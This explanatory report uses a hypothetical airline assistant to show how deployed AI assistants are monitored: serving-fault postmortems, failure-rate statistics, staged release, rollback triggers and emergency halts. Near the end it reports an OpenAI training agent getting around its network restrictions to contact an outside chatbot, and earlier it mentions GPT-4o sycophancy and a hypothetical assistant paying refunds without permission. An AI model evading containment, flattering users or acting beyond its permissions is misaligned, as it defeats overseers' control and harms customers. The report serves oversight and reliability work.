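OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

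OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. This policy would have stopped the April update, but it might also delay good ones. OpenAI does not report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. When a tester feels uneasy, an operator could ask for examples, turn them into a test and run it on both the old and new versions.

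### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in detail.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

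The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. Some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault could discard the most probable token. Before the software draws a token, it ranks the candidates and removes the least probable ones. On one type of chip, some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens first, and the most probable token was sometimes lost. Anthropic introduced a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes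 returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. In the bereavement example, such a fault could discard "before", despite its probability of 0.98, and make the software choose "after".

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. The company's benchmarks had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic began investigating in late August and deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

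Customers could not rely on the public status page to know when the problem was fixed. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September, but according to the linked postmortem, the routing fix was still being rolled out on Amazon's platform.

### The same model on different hosts

The effect of the routing fault varied greatly with where customers bought the model. Anthropic reports that misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall, but at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either of these outside platforms.

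Anthropic sets a common standard for all the platforms that serve Claude, but an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may not have one. Each host chooses its own chips, software and numerical precision, and some store the parameters at lower precision to save memory, which can change the answers. Differences between hosts could therefore be larger than they were for Claude, so an operator should name the host in its operating conditions.

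Asking both hosts the same questions makes a small difference in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose the airline asks both the same 1,000 questions. Only host A is right on 25 of them, only host B is right on 10, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. Their accuracy differs by only 1.5 percentage points, but if they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen less than one time in fifty.

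### The monitoring procedure

The airline could monitor its assistant as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations every day, with extra conversations on high-risk topics such as refunds.
2. Mark them with a fixed grader, keeping the grading model, its instructions and the failure definitions the same. If the grader has to change, run the old and new graders on the same conversations for a while.
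3. Record exposure, meaning how many conversations took place and how many the grader marked, broken down by topic, version and host.
4. Test whether the failure rate has changed by more than chance would explain.
5. If it has, read the failures and compare their dates with recent changes to the system.
6. Correct the cause.
7. Retest, and add the failure to the fixed test questions.

Monitoring needs a fixed grader and a record of how much the assistant is used. Otherwise, a stricter grading model or a busy week could make the assistant look worse.

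### Telling a change from chance

Suppose the airline marks 5,000 conversations a day and looks for replies that stray from permitted topics. The usual failure rate is 0.2%, so it expects 10 failures a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of 10, or 3.16. A common alarm limit is three standard deviations (three sigma) above the average:

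10 + 3 × 3.16 ≈ 19.5

The alarm goes off when there are at least 20 failures in a day. On an ordinary day the chance of that is about 0.3%, so the airline can expect a false alarm roughly once every 290 days. If the failure rate doubles, to an average of 20 a day, the chance of an alarm is about 53% on any one day and about 90% within three days.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate rises by half, to 15 failures a day, the daily limit catches it after eight days on average. A cumulative sum is faster because it carries evidence over from one day to the next:

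new sum = max(0, old sum + today's failures − 12.5)

The 12.5 is halfway between 10 and 15, so the sum tends to stay near zero at the old rate and grow at the new one. Suppose the airline raises an alarm when the sum passes 10. Counts of 14, 17, 13 and 18 on successive days bring the sum to 1.5, 6, 6.5 and 12, so the alarm comes on the fourth day, although no day's count reached 20. A lower limit would catch changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

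These calculations must use confirmed failures rather than raw flags. The imperfect grader described earlier, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good replies, would flag about 159 conversations on an ordinary day and 167 after the failure rate doubled. Chance alone moves the number of flags by about 12, so the increase would be very hard to detect. To confirm the failures, staff would have to read the flagged conversations, which would take a little over five hours a day at two minutes each.

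Failures that cluster also cause false alarms. If the daily counts had twice the variance of independent events, about 3% of ordinary days, or roughly one a month, would exceed the limit. In the self-driving data, Pan and colleagues found about three times the expected variance for Pony AI, but close to the expected variance for Cruise and Zoox. The airline would have to estimate the variance from its own records before setting a limit.

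Wrong refund advice is much rarer. At the tolerance of 10 per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 5,000 a day would contain half a failure on average. The airline would need to pool 20 days of results to expect 10 failures. If the rate doubled, there would still be only an even chance of raising the alarm, and about 67 more customers than usual would get wrong advice in those 20 days. If the airline marked all of its roughly 1,700 refund conversations a day, it would expect 10 failures every three days. Staff would have about 53 flags a day to check, which is less than two hours' work.

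A fault that affects few conversations can remain hidden even in a large sample. Suppose misrouting a conversation raises its chance of failure tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%. If 0.8% of conversations are misrouted, the share that Anthropic's first fault affected initially, the expected number of failures rises only from 10 to 10.7 a day. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to about 24, and the alarm will probably sound on the first day. If the airline recorded which server handled each conversation, it could compare servers and might find the fault before it spread.

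### Privacy limits on monitoring

The most useful evidence of a failure is often a private conversation. Anthropic reports that its privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially unreported ones, and that this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Relaxing the controls might have shortened the investigation, but it would have exposed the conversations of many users who had received good answers.

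The airline can avoid part of this conflict by running its fixed test questions on the live service as often as it likes, because they contain no customer data. Anthropic also decided to test its production systems continuously. Such tests are good at finding faults in how the model is served, but they cannot detect new kinds of requests or faults that nobody has written a test for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

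To find those, a person or a model has to examine real conversations. The airline could remove names and booking numbers, let a grading model read the sample, and show staff only the flagged cases and a small random selection. It could delete the text after a few weeks but keep the record of versions, retrieved passages and tool calls. Pan and colleagues accept that operators may protect sensitive content, provided they keep enough information to reconstruct what happened. If the airline also removes the ticket type and dates, however, staff cannot judge whether a refund was correct.

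Relying only on conversations that customers report would protect privacy better, but it would not give a failure rate, because customers who believe a false answer have no reason to report it.

### Incident reports and corrective action

Reliability engineers learn from failures through a standard procedure called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Staff record each failure with its severity and the state of the system, find the cause, correct it, and then check whether the failure rate has fallen.

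Pan and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into four levels. For the airline, an outdated policy page would be a component failure. An assistant that keeps retrying a refund after an error has a failure in its operating loop, and one that pays a refund without permission has a failure of conduct. If nobody is responsible for updating the policy pages, that is a failure of governance. One incident can involve several levels. If the airline corrected the outdated page but still had nobody responsible for updates, the next page to go out of date could cause the same problem.

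Operators also need some statistics to tell whether a correction worked. Suppose the airline removes an outdated page and cases of wrong refund advice fall from 110 to 80 per 50,000 conversations. If failures are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(110 + 80), or about 14, so a drop of 30 would be unlikely to happen by chance. If the variance were twice as large, the standard deviation would be about 19 and the evidence would be weak. Operators also tend to make corrections after unusually bad months, and the next month will usually be better even if the correction did nothing.

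Staff need a way to report problems that managers would prefer to ignore. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that lets any OpenAI employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, though complex cases can take longer. Employees whose concerns are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The procedure is voluntary, and an OpenAI research lead said the industry has no shared disclosure standard.

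Like Charlotin's count of court cases, published incidents rarely show how often something goes wrong, and a company that searches harder for failures will report more of them. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident accounts to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them unless exposure is known.

### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can harm. OpenAI moves its most advanced models from isolated research to internal use and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. Internal use can reveal failures that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

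The airline could give a new version 1% of its traffic for a week, then 10%, then 50%. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the version would be expected to produce this much wrong refund advice:

| Share of traffic | Refund conversations in a week | Expected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1,167 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 5,833 | 11.7 |

The 1% stage would quickly expose a version that got every refund answer wrong, and would limit the damage to about 117 customers. It would not detect a doubled failure rate, which the airline would have a chance of noticing only at the 50% stage. Running the old and new versions at the same time makes the comparison fairer, because a storm would affect both.

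The airline should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a version. After a release, the people who worked on it will be tempted to explain away bad results. It might use these invented triggers:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| 20 off-topic replies in a day's sample of 5,000 | Investigate that day |
| 20 confirmed cases of wrong refund advice in three days | Restore the previous version |
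| 17 confirmed cases of wrong refund advice in one day | Pass all refund questions to staff |
| One confirmed disclosure of another passenger's booking | Cut off access to the booking system |
| No grading results for an hour | Stop automatic refunds and alert staff |

Restoring the previous version (a rollback) has a lower threshold than passing refund questions to staff because it costs much less. Handing over all of the roughly 1,700 daily refund conversations, at C$8 each, would cost about C$13,000 a day. If the failure rate doubled to 0.4%, wrong answers would cost less than that, about C$5,400 a day at C$812 each. A complete handover becomes worthwhile at a failure rate of about 1%, or 17 wrong answers a day.

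A rollback works only if the airline has kept the earlier model, system prompt, documents and tool settings together. If a policy has changed since then, the airline would also have to update the old documents. Rollbacks can also be slow. OpenAI needed 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, and the airline's assistant would handle about 33,000 conversations in that time. A quick change to the system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime, as it did for OpenAI, but the airline should test that change too.

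### Halting a system

Some failures are too dangerous for a system to keep running while staff investigate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if Control Room itself fails.

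凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from the model, the serving software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. This figure does not apply to ChatGPT, because Control Room covers research jobs and OpenAI's customer services have separate emergency measures.

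People can take much longer to decide to halt a system than a machine takes to carry out the halt. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before it stopped. *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026) reports that the planned automatic stop did not work and that staff were unsure whether to halt the job.

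A rule that stops the job by default would leave staff less room to hesitate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an OpenAI rule that stops the process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. If such a rule had worked in September, it would have ended the job within about 45 minutes. However, it also interrupts legitimate work whenever staff cannot resolve a false alarm in time.

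Halting by default makes sense for the airline's refund payments, which are hard to recover, but less so for questions about opening hours. Switching off the whole assistant during a storm would leave thousands of customers waiting for staff. The airline should therefore be able to stop payments, refund advice and general answers separately, and should rehearse stopping each one.

The airline should also decide what evidence it will need before restarting. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more red-teaming. This was its second pause in less than three months, and the controls it added after the first had not prevented the September incident.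 The airline should likewise try to reproduce the original failure after correcting it, and then test for related failures, before restoring the assistant's access to refunds.
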